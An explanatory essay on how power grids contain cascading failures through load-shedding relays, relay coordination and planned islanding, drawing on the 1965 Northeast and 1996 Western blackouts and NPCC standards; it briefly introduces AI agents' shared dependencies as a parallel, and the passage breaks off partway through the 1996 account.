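# Load shedding, islanding and relay standards as rules for containing failures, in power grids and among AI agents

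## How a power grid fails and how one failure spreads

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage transmission lines and local wires that delivers electricity to customers. When one part fails, the disturbance can overload or disrupt other parts and make them disconnect too, so a fault on a single line can black out a whole region. Engineers call this a cascade, a chain in which each failure helps to cause the next. Since the 1960s, utilities have built automatic defences against cascades. Some cut off a share of customers, some split the network into pieces, and some restrict when equipment may disconnect itself. Many of these defences are now legally required in North America, with numerical criteria that an auditor can check.

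The question of whether comparable rules could bind AI agents is newer. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, services or other agents. A person or a program gives it a goal. The model at its core picks an action, such as running code or sending a message, then uses the result to pick the next one. Failures can spread among agents too, because agents depend on one another and on shared systems. Some of this dependence is deliberate. For example, a company's purchasing agent requests a price from a supplier's sales agent, which first gets a delivery date from a haulier's agent. Some of it is unplanned. All three agents may run on the same model, call the same cloud service or read the same database, and an outage or a wrong entry there affects all of them.

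### Balance, frequency and inertia

Storing electricity in bulk is expensive, so generators have to produce nearly all of it at the instant customers use it. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, explains that alternating current flows along every available path from the generators to the customers, and operators cannot steer it with a valve as they could a liquid in a pipe.

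Alternating current reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is the number of full cycles per second, 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, and depends on how fast the generators spin. All the conventional generators on a connected grid turn in step, so NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, treats each such grid as a single large machine. North America has four of these grids, called interconnections: the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Quebec. Only a few direct-current links join them, and each keeps its own frequency.

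If customers draw more power than the generators' engines and turbines supply, the energy stored in the generators' rotation makes up the difference, so they slow down and frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, they speed up and frequency rises. NERC compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. A change in flow at any point changes the level throughout the tank. Similarly, in FERC's example, the sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky lowers frequency from Miami to Toronto.

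This makes frequency convenient for automatic defence, because a device in any substation can measure it and detect whether the whole interconnection is short of power, without a message from a control centre. Frequency is not perfectly uniform, though. NERC says the effect of losing a generator takes a handful of seconds to spread across an interconnection. During the power surge in the August 2003 blackout, frequency reached 60.7 Hz at Lambton and 60.4 Hz at Niagara, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

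How fast frequency falls depends on inertia, the energy stored in the spinning generators. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, work through a simple case. Thirty generators of 1,000 megawatts (MW) each serve a demand of 30,000 MW, and one of them fails. Customers go on drawing 30,000 MW. Each of the 29 remaining generators still receives enough steam for 1,000 MW and gives up another 34 MW or so from its own rotation. At 60 Hz each holds about 4,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, so together they hold about 116,000. Rotational energy varies with the square of speed, which means that losing 1% of the energy costs only about half a percent of the speed. The initial rate of change of frequency is therefore:

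rate = (60 ÷ 2) × missing power ÷ stored energy = 30 × 1,000 ÷ 116,000 ≈ 0.26 Hz per second

The grid's frequency falls to about 59.7 Hz after one second and 59.5 Hz after roughly two. At 59.5 Hz, relays in most of the United States begin to disconnect customers. The grid would reach that level in only about one second if it lost 2,000 MW instead, and in more than six seconds if it lost 500 MW. The smaller loss leaves so much more time because many motors draw less power as they slow, and this reduction offsets a larger share of a small shortfall.

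The same formula explains why small grids are harder to protect. Doubling the size of a grid roughly doubles its stored energy, but the largest single failure need not grow. Denholm and colleagues put the largest loss that planners prepared for at 2,750 MW in Texas and 4,500 MW in the Eastern Interconnection. That was 6.4% of average demand in Texas and 1.3% in the East. Inertia also changes with the hour, because a conventional power station contributes all of its inertia whenever it is spinning in step with the grid, even at part load, and none when it is off. Losing a generator can therefore be riskier on a night of low demand, when few stations are running, than on an afternoon of high demand. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and do not inherently add inertia.

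Inertia only delays the fall in frequency. On an ordinary day, governors stop it. A governor is a control on each generator that senses the drop in speed and opens a valve to admit more steam, gas or water. With a typical setting, according to NERC, a frequency error of 5%, or 3 Hz, changes the generator's output by its full amount, so a drop of 0.3 Hz raises it by a tenth of that. The generator can respond only if it was running below its maximum. Valves and boilers also take time, and Denholm and colleagues put the usual rate of increase at 0.3% to 2% of a plant's capacity per second. In their example, output starts to rise after about half a second, the frequency stops falling after about three seconds, slightly above 59.6 Hz, and no customer loses power. Governors steady the frequency but don't return it to 60 Hz. Control centres do that over the following minutes by ordering certain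 plants to produce more.

### Faults, relays and breakers

A fault is a short circuit, in which current leaves its intended path, usually in very large amounts. Faults happen when lightning strikes a line or when a tree or an animal touches one. A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency. When the measurement passes a limit, the relay signals a breaker, a heavy switch that disconnects the line or machine. Engineers say that the relay "trips" the line.

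Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so a relay will often close the breaker again after a short pause and open it for good only if the fault is still there. Utilities also install backup relays, which act after a time delay in case the nearest relay or its breaker fails. A backup relay disconnects a larger area to clear the fault, so engineers set the delays to let the relay nearest the fault act first. This is called relay coordination. If a relay acts when it should not, or fails to act when it should, the event is called a misoperation.

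Most of these relays are designed to protect individual pieces of equipment, not the grid as a whole. At very low frequency, for example, the blades of a large turbine can vibrate until they break, so a relay trips the generator to prevent expensive damage. But this also takes power away from a grid that is already short of it, so a relay that works as its owner intended can still make a blackout bigger.

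### The routes of a cascade

NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) defines cascading as the "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements triggered by an incident at any location." The loss of one element can cause the loss of the next in three main ways.

**Overloaded lines.** When a line trips, the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining lines, which heat up, stretch and sag towards the ground. Suppose a city draws 900 MW over three identical lines, each able to carry 400 MW safely. If a relay trips one by mistake, the other two must carry 450 MW each. Twenty minutes later, one of these sags into a tree and trips on the resulting fault. The last line now carries all 900 MW, more than twice its limit. Its relay opens the breaker within seconds and the city loses power, although only one of the three lines had a fault.

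Falling frequency is most dangerous in an island, a part of the grid that runs on its own after losing its connections to the rest. An island has its own frequency, and its generation and demand are whatever happened to lie inside its borders when it separated. Suppose an island has 1,000 MW of demand and four power stations of 200 MW each, all at full output. Generation is 200 MW short of demand, and the stations store 3,200 megawatt-seconds of energy in total. By the formula above, ignoring the small drop in demand as motors slow, frequency starts to fall at nearly 1.9 Hz per second. After about 1.3 seconds it passes 57.5 Hz, where a relay trips one of the stations to protect its turbine. The island loses a quarter of its stored energy with that station, and the shortfall grows to 400 MW. Frequency then falls at about 5 Hz per second, and the other stations trip almost immediately.

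**Voltage out of range.** Motors, transformers and heavily loaded lines need reactive power, the part of the flow that builds up electric and magnetic fields and does no work. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so generators or other equipment near the customers have to supply it. Where it runs short, voltage drops. For example, a town might be fed by two long lines and one small local power station. If the station fails on a hot evening and voltage drops by 10%, the air conditioners still draw nearly the same power, so the lines must carry about 11% more current. The reactive power that a line uses up grows with the square of the current, so it rises by about 23%. This deepens the shortage and voltage drops again, until motors stall or relays trip the lines. Voltage can also go too high, typically when demand is light and there is a surplus of reactive power. Equipment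 then disconnects to protect its insulation, and if that equipment was absorbing some of the surplus, voltage rises further.

Real cascades combine these routes. On 14 August 2003, several lines in northern Ohio touched trees and tripped, and others tripped on overload, leaving the area around Cleveland cut off from most of its supply. Frequency there dropped quickly. The Task Force found that automatic equipment disconnected about 1,750 MW of demand within eleven seconds, but the remaining generators still could not meet the demand that was left. Power stations then tripped one after another on low frequency, including a 1,223 MW nuclear unit. Voltage also fell steeply, but the Task Force concluded that this accompanied the blackout's later spread rather than causing it.

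### Containing a failure and preventing one

Much of utilities' reliability work is meant to keep cascades from starting. They trim trees, maintain equipment and keep spare generation running. Above all, they follow the N-1 criterion, which requires operators to run the grid so that it can lose its most important single generator or line and stay within its emergency limits. The city in the example was breaking this rule from the start. Its three lines could carry 400 MW each, so it could safely import only 800 MW, the amount two lines can carry if the third fails. After a failure, operators have at most 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it could survive the next one.

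This kind of prevention is limited because the rule covers only the failures that planners thought of, generally one at a time. FERC's staff note in their primer that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts when it passed the reliability law. Containment rules apply once prevention has failed. They all work by taking a small, deliberate loss early to avoid a large, unplanned one.

In the invented island, a device that cut off 200 MW of customers in the first fraction of a second would have restored the balance between supply and demand. A fifth of the demand would have gone unserved instead of all of it. Operators who split a grid on purpose follow the same reasoning when they disconnect the ties between regions. Relay coordination also follows it by disconnecting only the faulted line.

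Engineers must decide which customers will lose power months or years ahead and store that decision in relay settings, because an island's frequency can fall from 60 to 57.5 Hz in little more than a second. That leaves an operator no time to read a screen, let alone choose which neighbourhoods to disconnect. Settings that cut too little demand let the collapse continue, as happened around Cleveland, while settings that cut too much send frequency above its normal range, where generators also trip. A defence that acts unnecessarily blacks out customers whose supply was never in danger.

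### Who must comply in North America

NERC, a non-profit corporation, writes the reliability standards. FERC, the federal regulator, approves them or sends them back. It can order NERC to address a particular problem but cannot write a standard itself. Once FERC has approved a standard, it binds the registered users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid in the United States. According to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, six regional bodies carry out audits and investigations, and NERC can impose penalties, which FERC reviews. Those bound by the standards include the utilities that own and run lines and power stations, as well as planning coordinators, which study a wide area as a whole and fit together the plans of the companies within it. NERC (2026) prepared an alert on the risks from large computing loads for planning coordinators as well as the owners and operators of transmission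 lines. In Canada, authority over reliability lies mainly with the provinces.

Utilities set up NERC in 1968 in response to the Northeast blackout of 1965, and for decades compliance with its rules was voluntary and rested on peer pressure. According to FERC's *reliability explainer*, the blackout of 2003 led to the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which called for mandatory standards, and FERC certified NERC as the body responsible for them in 2006.

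## Automatic load shedding after the 1965 Northeast blackout

On the evening of 9 November 1965, most of the north-eastern United States and a large part of Ontario lost power. The Federal Power Commission (1965), FERC's predecessor, investigated and reported to the president within a month. It estimated that the blackout covered 80,000 square miles and affected about 30 million people. Some got power back within minutes, but New York City did not have full service until seven the next morning.

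### The relay at Niagara

In 1965, five 230-kilovolt lines carried power towards Toronto from the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric station, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. Each line had a backup relay. Because a breaker failure had shut down the whole station in 1956, its owner, Ontario Hydro, reset these relays in January 1963 to cover more kinds of failure. The relays now needed to be sensitive enough to detect faults beyond the next switching point along the line. The engineers set them to trip at about 375 MW, although each line could safely carry considerably more.

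In 1963 the lines carried much less than 375 MW. By November 1965, emergency outages at a new steam plant had left Ontario short of generation, imports from the United States had grown, and the winter peak was approaching. The average flow on one of the lines reached 356 MW. Flows fluctuate, and at 5:16:11 p.m. the flow on this line reached the relay's limit. The relay tripped the line, which had no fault on it. The other four lines took up its load, exceeded their own limits and tripped within about two and a half seconds. Ontario Hydro told the Federal Power Commission that its operating staff had not known of the 375 MW setting.

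About 1,500 MW that had been flowing to Toronto from the stations on both banks of the river surged into New York State, where the lines could not carry it. The Niagara generators fell out of step with the rest of the grid, and relays opened the main lines across the state less than a second after the last Toronto line had tripped. Four seconds after the first relay acted, the region had split into four parts, not counting an area of Maine and New Hampshire that kept its supply.

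The piece of the grid around the St. Lawrence River did best. Planners there had foreseen the loss of the lines, so relays automatically tripped five of the power station's 16 generators, and the others kept supplying nearby aluminium works, a city and an air base. Nobody had foreseen the loss of all five lines at Niagara. Once the area on the American side separated, it had far too much generation, so its frequency rose and the steam plants shut down to protect their turbines. The Beck generators shut down within a minute and a half because their controls had used up their oil pressure responding to the swings in load. That left the area short of power, and its frequency fell. Ontario, which had been short of power from the start, split into three parts and dropped some 3,800 MW of demand.

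The fourth piece included New York City and most of New England. It was short of generation by roughly 1,100 MW but still had power.

### Twelve minutes in the control rooms

The fourth piece had enough unused capacity to cover its shortage, about 1,650 MW in generators already running in New England and south-eastern New York. But most of it was in steam plants, which could not raise their output quickly enough.

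Consolidated Edison, which supplied New York City, had 47 steam units running with a capacity of about 5,900 MW and a load of about 4,800 MW. Nearly a third of the margin, some 350 MW, was in a single machine, Ravenswood No. 3, which added only 110 MW before the blackout. The extra load on the company's generators was between 600 and 800 MW for the first two minutes. It rose well above 1,000 MW at about 5:19 p.m., when power that had been arriving from the Connecticut utilities began to flow the other way. Falling frequency slowed the pumps and fans in the power stations, so the boilers produced less steam. The stations shut down one after another, and by 5:28 p.m. the city was dark.

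The operator on duty had full authority to cut off customers or to open the ties to neighbouring companies. The Federal Power Commission found several reasons why neither happened in time. Under an industry guide, operators' prime consideration was to keep the systems connected. They could open an overloaded tie only if the overload persisted after they had asked the neighbour for relief and their equipment was in danger. Neither Consolidated Edison nor the regional group had instructions specifying a frequency at which to open a tie or disconnect a district. The instruments may not have shown the situation clearly. Consolidated Edison also had no large industrial customers to drop in an emergency.

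The operator also had reasons to wait, because separating early takes power away from neighbours in trouble, and Consolidated Edison had held its system together through an earlier spell of low frequency. The operator eventually tried to cut the ties to upstate New York, but the system still collapsed. The Commission thought that shedding some districts in time might have kept the power on in the rest of the city.

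Frequency in New York fell over minutes, far more slowly than in the small island described earlier, but people still could not act fast enough. The Commission warned that removing load by hand, or by calling a switching centre, might take too long to stop such a decline.

### From a recommendation to a common practice

The Commission recommended that utilities consider load shedding among their emergency procedures, but did not prescribe automatic shedding. It left open whether utilities should rely on automatic devices or on operators with better information and more precise rules. Its advisory panel of engineers asked for a review of automatic devices to trip major ties, generation and "non-critical load". Consolidated Edison replied that it was studying methods of load shedding.

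Automatic load shedding was already more than ten years old in 1965. GE Vernova's *Load Shedding, Load Restoration and Generator Protection*, a relay maker's guide, lists a 1944 paper on frequency relays, a 1954 paper on a load-shedding programme in the Pacific Northwest and a 1955 committee report titled "Automatic Load Shedding". But adoption was patchy even after the blackout. On 5 June 1967 some 13 million people in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Maryland lost power. According to the Federal Power Commission's preliminary account, included in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (1967), a 230-kilovolt line near Philadelphia developed a fault, and its control scheme deliberately disconnected a pumped-storage station that was generating 440 MW. Other stations then disconnected too. Dispatchers ordered a 5% cut in voltage to reduce demand,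 but too late to help.

Only one of the twelve companies in that power pool, Jersey Central, had automatic shedding. It could drop 30% of its load, but it lost power along with its neighbours. One company's relays cannot make up the shortage of a whole pool, so utilities across an island have to agree on what share of load to shed. Lee White, the Commission's chairman, told the senators about a disturbance in southern California where automatic shedding had matched load to the remaining generation and the system had kept running. White still gave priority to strong ties between utilities.

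The Commission's full report, *Prevention of power failures* (1967), appeared twenty months after the Northeast blackout. Friedlander's 1968 article of the same name summarised the report's 34 recommendations as a call for utilities to plan and run their grids together. Automatic load shedding spread in these years, though at first it was not legally required. In 1968 John Berdy of General Electric wrote the application guide that GE Vernova reprints. Its method is still a good introduction to how the schemes work.

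### Thresholds, blocks and delays

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) uses relays in substations across the area, each set to open particular breakers at a particular frequency. One early electronic model in the guide counts the pulses from an oscillator, which produces two million a second, during each cycle of the supply. The count is about 33,333 at 60 Hz and rises to about 33,613 at 59.5 Hz because each cycle lasts slightly longer. The relay opens its breakers if the count stays above the set number for three cycles in a row, a twentieth of a second, but a single normal cycle resets it.

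The settings for most of the Northeast come from the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), the regional reliability body. FERC approved the second version of NPCC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* in 2020. A company with a peak load of at least 100 MW must arrange five stages:

| Stage | Threshold | Time from threshold to disconnection | Share of the company's load |
|---|---|---|---|
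| 1 | 59.5 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% |
| 2 | 59.3 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% |
| 3 | 59.1 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% |
| 4 | 58.9 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% |
| 5 | 59.5 Hz | 10 s | 2–3% |

The first load-shedding threshold has to lie below any frequency that an ordinary failure causes. On a large interconnection, ordinary failures lower frequency only slightly. The Federal Power Commission reported that when the Tennessee Valley Authority lost a plant generating 1,250 MW in January 1964, frequency fell by only 0.05 Hz. A fall of 0.5 Hz usually means that an area has separated from the rest of the grid or that something much bigger has failed.

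The scheme must shed its last block of load before the remaining generators disconnect. Low frequency can damage turbine blades, and it also slows the pumps and fans in steam plants, which is how New York's steam plants shut down in 1965. According to GE Vernova, a hydroelectric plant can tolerate a 10% drop in frequency, but a thermal plant is sensitive to a drop of 5%, or 3 Hz.

NPCC therefore requires utilities to plan their shedding so that frequency never falls below 58.0 Hz, and generators to stay connected unless frequency falls below a specified curve. Some nuclear units cannot meet the curve because of their licences and may trip at up to 57.8 Hz. Other old units that trip too early need "compensatory" shedding, in which relays disconnect extra customers before or as the unit trips. The extra load must equal the unit's average output over the previous two years.

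Load is shed in several blocks, at successively lower frequencies, because a relay in a substation cannot measure how many megawatts the island is missing. Frequency indicates the shortage roughly, since a large shortage pushes it through more thresholds than a small one. Berdy argued against relying instead on the rate at which frequency falls to shed all the necessary load at once. That rate depends directly on the size of the shortage, but generators swing against each other after a disturbance, so frequency falls in waves and the rate differs from place to place. In one simulated loss of 15% of generation, frequency at one point initially fell at 3.5 Hz per second, while the other points averaged less than 1 Hz per second. A relay at the first point would have responded as if about 33% of generation had been lost, and cut off far too many customers. Waiting for the waves to average out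 would probably use up the time saved by shedding everything at once.

Load shedding includes a short delay because the breaker needs time to open and the relay needs time to rule out a false reading. Electric motors can cause such a reading. If a substation with many motors loses its supply, the motors act briefly as generators while they coast down, so the relay measures a voltage with a falling frequency although the grid is healthy. It may then lock the feeders open, leaving customers without power when the line comes back. One remedy was to wait about 20 cycles, or a third of a second. Another is to block the relay when voltage is low. But voltage also drops in a real emergency, so a blocking threshold that is too high would prevent shedding when the island needs it. NPCC requires its planners to review these blocking settings at least every five years.

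The fifth stage is for when the first blocks stop the fall but there is too little spare generation to bring frequency back up. It sheds a little more load after frequency has been below 59.5 Hz for ten seconds. NPCC's design limit for time below that level is 30 seconds.

### Choosing the customers

A UFLS relay usually opens a feeder, a local line that serves a whole neighbourhood or industrial estate, so everyone on it loses power together. NPCC specifies how much load each company must put on the relays and lets the company choose the feeders. The company must record the location and size of each block. The standard contains no list of exempt customers.

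The engineers who advised the Federal Power Commission in 1965 also wrote of critical and non-critical load without defining either. The utilities' actions that night give some idea of what they considered critical. Rochester's utility restored its first hospital circuit at 7:45 p.m., then the other hospitals and the water pumping stations, and then everyone else. Utilities commonly keep feeders of this kind off the load-shedding relays. Rochester could switch them separately because its feeders branched outward from the substations. New York and Boston had networks in which several feeders supplied the same streets, which made selective switching harder.

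Exempting a hospital from load shedding also exempts the shops and flats on its feeder, so the company must shed its 28% or so from the remaining feeders. An exempt hospital still loses power if the shedding fails and the island collapses. The Federal Power Commission recommended that hospitals, airports, tunnels and other services that could not tolerate any interruption arrange their own auxiliary supply. In 1965 fewer than half of New York City's 150 or so hospitals had adequate emergency power.

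The load on a feeder also changes with the hour and the season. An office district that makes up 7% of a company's demand on a summer afternoon may be a much smaller share at night. NPCC accepts that the percentages are exact only at peak, and companies report once a year what each stage would have shed at their own peak hour. They count net load, which is the feeder's demand minus any generation connected to it, because opening the breaker disconnects both.

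According to NPCC's *Status of Underfrequency Load Shedding Program* (2016), utilities in New York State had a combined peak of 31,266 MW in 2015. The four fast stages would have cut off about 8,660 MW of it, or 27.7%, and the slow stage another 667 MW. The total was close to plan, but individual companies varied. New York State Electric & Gas had only 5.5% in its second stage and 0.2% in its fifth. Consolidated Edison went well beyond the programme by adding three blocks of about 7% at 58.7, 58.5 and 58.3 Hz. Its relays could disconnect 6,207 MW in all, slightly more than half of its peak load. On the evening of the 1965 blackout, four blocks of 7% of Consolidated Edison's load would have come to about 1,340 MW, comparable to the extra burden that brought its system down.

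Small companies have few feeders and cannot divide their load so finely. NPCC allows those with a peak between 50 and 100 MW to use two blocks of 14% to 25% each, and those between 25 and 50 MW to use a single block of 28% to 50%. Companies in the same potential island may also combine their feeders and comply jointly.

Reconnecting customers takes longer than disconnecting them. If utilities reconnect them too quickly, frequency in the island drops, the relays shed them again, and the cycle can repeat. Research cited by GE Vernova suggests reconnecting a block only when the running generators have at least three times its size in spare capacity. In the western grid, the regional body WECC allowed automatic restoration to begin no sooner than 30 minutes after frequency had recovered above 59.95 Hz, and to return at most 2% of the system's load every five minutes. At that rate, the last customers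 in a 28% cut would wait about an hour and a half.

### The formula and a worked example

Engineers usually describe inertia with a constant, H, measured in seconds. H is the energy stored in the spinning generators divided by their capacity. A generator with H = 4 s stores enough energy to supply its full rated output for four seconds with no steam or water at all. The formula from the previous section then becomes:

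initial rate of change = nominal frequency × power deficit ÷ (2 × H × online generator capacity)

Suppose an island separates with 10,000 MW of load and 7,500 MW of generation. Its online capacity is 7,500 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit in which engineers rate generators, and H is 4 s. The deficit is 2,500 MW, so frequency starts to fall at:

60 × 2,500 ÷ (2 × 4 × 7,500) = 2.5 Hz per second

The four load-shedding stages have thresholds at 59.5, 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 Hz. Each stage disconnects 7% of the load, or 700 MW, 0.3 s after frequency falls below its threshold. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that generator output stays constant and demand does not fall with frequency.

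Frequency falls past 59.5 Hz after 0.20 s and 58.9 Hz after 0.44 s. The relays disconnect the first block at 0.50 s, when frequency is 58.75 Hz, so all four stages have been triggered before any customer loses power. Shedding the first 700 MW cuts the deficit to 1,800 MW and slows the fall to 1.8 Hz per second. The rate drops to 1.1 Hz per second after the second block and 0.4 after the third. The fourth block is disconnected at 0.74 s, when frequency is just under 58.5 Hz. By then the relays have shed 2,800 MW to cover a deficit of 2,500 MW, so the island has 300 MW too much generation and its frequency rises at 0.3 Hz per second.

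The same island with H = 2 s stores half as much energy, so its frequency falls twice as fast, at 5 Hz per second.

| Event | Time, H = 4 s | Frequency, H = 4 s | Time, H = 2 s | Frequency, H = 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold passed | 0.20 s | 59.50 Hz | 0.10 s | 59.50 Hz |
| Fourth threshold passed | 0.44 s | 58.90 Hz | 0.22 s | 58.90 Hz |
| First 700 MW off | 0.50 s | 58.75 Hz | 0.40 s | 58.00 Hz |
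| Second 700 MW off | 0.58 s | 58.61 Hz | 0.44 s | 57.86 Hz |
| Third 700 MW off | 0.66 s | 58.52 Hz | 0.48 s | 57.77 Hz |
| Fourth 700 MW off | 0.74 s | 58.49 Hz | 0.52 s | 57.74 Hz |

The relays shed the same customers in both cases, but the low point is 0.75 Hz lower with H = 2 s. All of this difference arises in the 0.3 s between the first threshold and the first disconnection, when frequency falls by 1.5 Hz with H = 2 s and by 0.75 Hz in the other case. After the first block is disconnected, frequency falls another 0.26 Hz in both cases.

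These thresholds, block sizes and times come from NPCC's table for larger companies. The table also has a slow fifth stage, not included here, which would not act because frequency is back above 59.5 Hz within about four seconds. With H = 4 s, frequency stays above NPCC's floor of 58.0 Hz, but with H = 2 s it falls below both the floor and 57.8 Hz, where some nuclear units may trip. If one did, the deficit would grow again after all the fast blocks had already been shed.

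The example is somewhat pessimistic, because real demand falls with frequency. Berdy assumed that demand varies as frequency to the power of 1.5, so a 3% drop in frequency reduces demand by about 4.5%. With that assumption, the low point for H = 2 s is almost exactly 58.0 Hz, which leaves no margin.

Faster relays would stop the fall sooner. One combination in the GE Vernova guide takes four cycles for the relay and six for the breaker, about 0.17 s in total, and by the simple arithmetic it would stop the fall in the H = 2 s case at 58.4 Hz. But a faster relay has less time to reject false readings, and NPCC requires a relay delay of at least six cycles (0.10 s). NPCC also specifies a test in which frequency falls at 0.2 Hz per second. Frequency in the example islands falls 12 and 25 times as fast, so a relay whose speed depends on the rate of fall could behave differently there than in the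 test.

### Shedding too much

The 300 MW surplus in the example is fairly harmless. If all the generators had governors with the typical setting described earlier, they would reduce their output by 4% and frequency would settle about 0.1 Hz above normal. A more moderate shortage can have a worse result.

With the same 10,000 MW of load and H = 4 s, but with 8,700 MW of generation and 8,700 MVA of capacity, the deficit is 1,300 MW. Two blocks, totaling 1,400 MW, would cover it. Frequency falls at 1.12 Hz per second until the first block disconnects at 59.16 Hz. The second disconnects at 59.07 Hz, which stops the fall. But shortly before the second block disconnected, frequency passed 59.1 Hz and triggered the third stage, which disconnects another 700 MW about a quarter of a second after the second block. The island has then shed 2,100 MW, 800 MW more than the deficit.

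Frequency would rise at about 0.7 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would take roughly four seconds to pass 61.8 Hz, the highest level NPCC's design limits permit, even briefly. Generators could then trip, and the island would lose supply just after cutting off customers to match it, much as the Niagara area swung from surplus to shortage in 1965. Governors should prevent this by closing the valves within those few seconds, and with the typical setting frequency would settle near 60.3 Hz.

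Smaller blocks would reduce the excess, and wider gaps between thresholds would give each block time to work before the next one trips. But both changes would slow the scheme in a severe shortage, when an island with little inertia needs to disconnect several blocks almost at once. The NPCC settings work as intended if the shortage is small. With 9,400 MW of generation and the same load, for example, frequency falls at about 0.5 Hz per second, the first block disconnects at 59.36 Hz, and the other stages never act.

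## Planned separation into islands and the Western blackouts of 1996

If a grid breaks up by itself, it may form islands so short of power that load-shedding relays cannot save them. Some utilities therefore prepare for controlled separation, in which automatic equipment splits the grid first, along boundaries that engineers have chosen.

### Loss of synchronism

The generators on a grid all turn in step, but those in a region that exports power run slightly ahead of those in a region that imports it. Engineers measure this lead as an angle, which determines how much power flows between the regions:

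power = maximum transfer × sin(angle)

The maximum power flow depends on the voltage and the lines that join the regions. The flow peaks at an angle of 90° and falls as the angle widens further.

Suppose two identical lines, with a combined maximum of 3,000 MW, carry 1,400 MW from a northern region to a southern one, and the northern generators run 28° ahead of the southern ones. Then one line trips. The other line, with a maximum of 1,500 MW, carries only 700 MW at 28°, but the northern turbines still receive enough steam or water to export 1,400 MW. The surplus speeds up the northern generators and the shortage slows the southern ones, so the angle widens. At 69° the remaining line carries 1,400 MW again, but the northern generators are now turning faster than the southern ones, so the angle keeps widening. Past 111° the flow drops below 1,400 MW, the northern generators speed up again,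 and nothing pulls the two groups back together.

With these numbers, the angle passes 111° if we ignore friction and governors. If the lines had been carrying 1,200 MW at the start, the angle would have peaked at about 93° and swung back. The remaining line could have carried 1,400 MW steadily, but the grid could not withstand the swing after the other line was lost.

Engineers call this loss of synchronism, or say that the generators have fallen out of step, as those at Niagara did in 1965. When the angle reaches 180° in the example, the current in the line is more than four times its original value and the voltage halfway along it is zero. Many relays detect faults by comparing voltage with current. High current and low voltage are also signs of a short circuit, so these relays trip the line.

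The grid tends to break where the voltage is lowest. That point depends on the electrical properties of the lines and generators, and a break there leaves each side with matching supply and demand only by luck.

### Planning the split

Znidi, Davarikia and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Layer Spectral Clustering Approach to Intentional Islanding In Bulk Power Systems*, call controlled separation a last resort against a cascade. Planners first identify which generators speed up and slow down together after a disturbance. These "coherent" generators should stay in the same island, and groups that swing against each other should be separated. Znidi and colleagues identify the groups by correlating frequency measurements from different substations. *Online Coherence Identification Using Dynamic Time Warping for Controlled Islanding* (2017) sorts generators by the shape of their swings, then assigns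 each substation without generators to one of the groups. Opening every line that joins two groups creates the islands.

Usually several cuts would separate the same generators. Engineers can choose the cut that leaves the smallest imbalance between supply and demand in each island, or the one with the smallest total flow on the opened lines, called power flow disruption. *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks* (2020) reviews both kinds of method and uses the second. *Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity* (2018) minimises imbalance, with an adjustable weight for keeping coherent generators together.

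The two aims can conflict. Suppose a city with 900 MW of demand and no power stations lies between two regions whose generators are swinging against each other. The west has 4,000 MW of generation and 3,200 MW of demand. The east has 3,000 MW of generation and 2,900 MW of demand. A line carries 100 MW from the city's northern substation to its southern one.

| | Cut west of the city | Cut east of the city |
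|---|---|---|
| Lines to open | West to northern substation, 700 MW; west to southern substation, 100 MW | Northern substation to east, 500 MW; east to southern substation, 600 MW |
| Total flow interrupted | 800 MW | 1,100 MW |
| Western island | 800 MW too much generation | 100 MW too little |
| Eastern island | 800 MW too little | 100 MW too much |
| Demand to shed | 800 MW | 100 MW |

The eastern cut is better for customers because the flows on its two lines run in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. But it interrupts more power in total. The southern substation loses the 600 MW it drew from the east and must draw power from the west instead. The line between the two substations, which carried 100 MW, might then have to carry as much as 600 MW. If it trips on overload, part of the city loses power anyway. *A Hybrid Submodular Optimization Approach to Controlled Islanding with Post-Disturbance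 Stability Guarantees* (2023) therefore considers the capacity of the remaining lines when selecting a cut.

The next decision is when to split the grid. A scheme can act as soon as certain important lines trip, which saves time but may split a grid that would have recovered. It can instead wait until the generators have clearly begun to fall out of step, which gives better evidence but leaves perhaps a second before ordinary relays start opening lines at random.

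A planned scheme can balance the islands as it creates them, without waiting for frequency to fall. The flows across the boundary show roughly how much power each side will gain or lose, so the scheme can trip that much generation on one side and shed that much demand on the other. Under-frequency relays then handle any remaining shortage.

To reconnect two islands, operators must first bring their frequencies, voltages and angles close together, because closing a breaker between mismatched islands causes another surge. An island that has collapsed completely needs a black-start generator, which can start without power from the grid. The 2023 method requires at least one in every island.

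### The break-up of 10 August 1996

The Western grid broke up twice in the summer of 1996, on 2 July and 10 August. The Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), WECC's predecessor, investigated both events. The House Committee on Resources' hearing record, *Bonneville/Western U.S. Power Outage* (1997), includes the WSCC's report on the August blackout.

10 August was a hot Saturday. Rivers in the Northwest were unusually full for the time of year, and the region was sending large amounts of hydroelectric power to California. The main route was the California–Oregon Intertie, three 500-kilovolt lines that were carrying about 4,350 MW, within their operating limit of 4,740 MW.

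By 3 p.m. two other 500-kilovolt lines in Oregon had touched trees and tripped, and the loss of the second had forced out a third. At 3:42 p.m. the heavily loaded Keeler–Allston line near Portland sagged too close to a tree and tripped, which overloaded the lines parallel to it. About five minutes later a faulty relay tripped one of these, and another sagged into a tree. Voltage fell, and the 13 generators at McNary Dam were already producing as much reactive power as they could sustain. Relays in their control equipment misoperated and tripped all 13 in little more than a minute.

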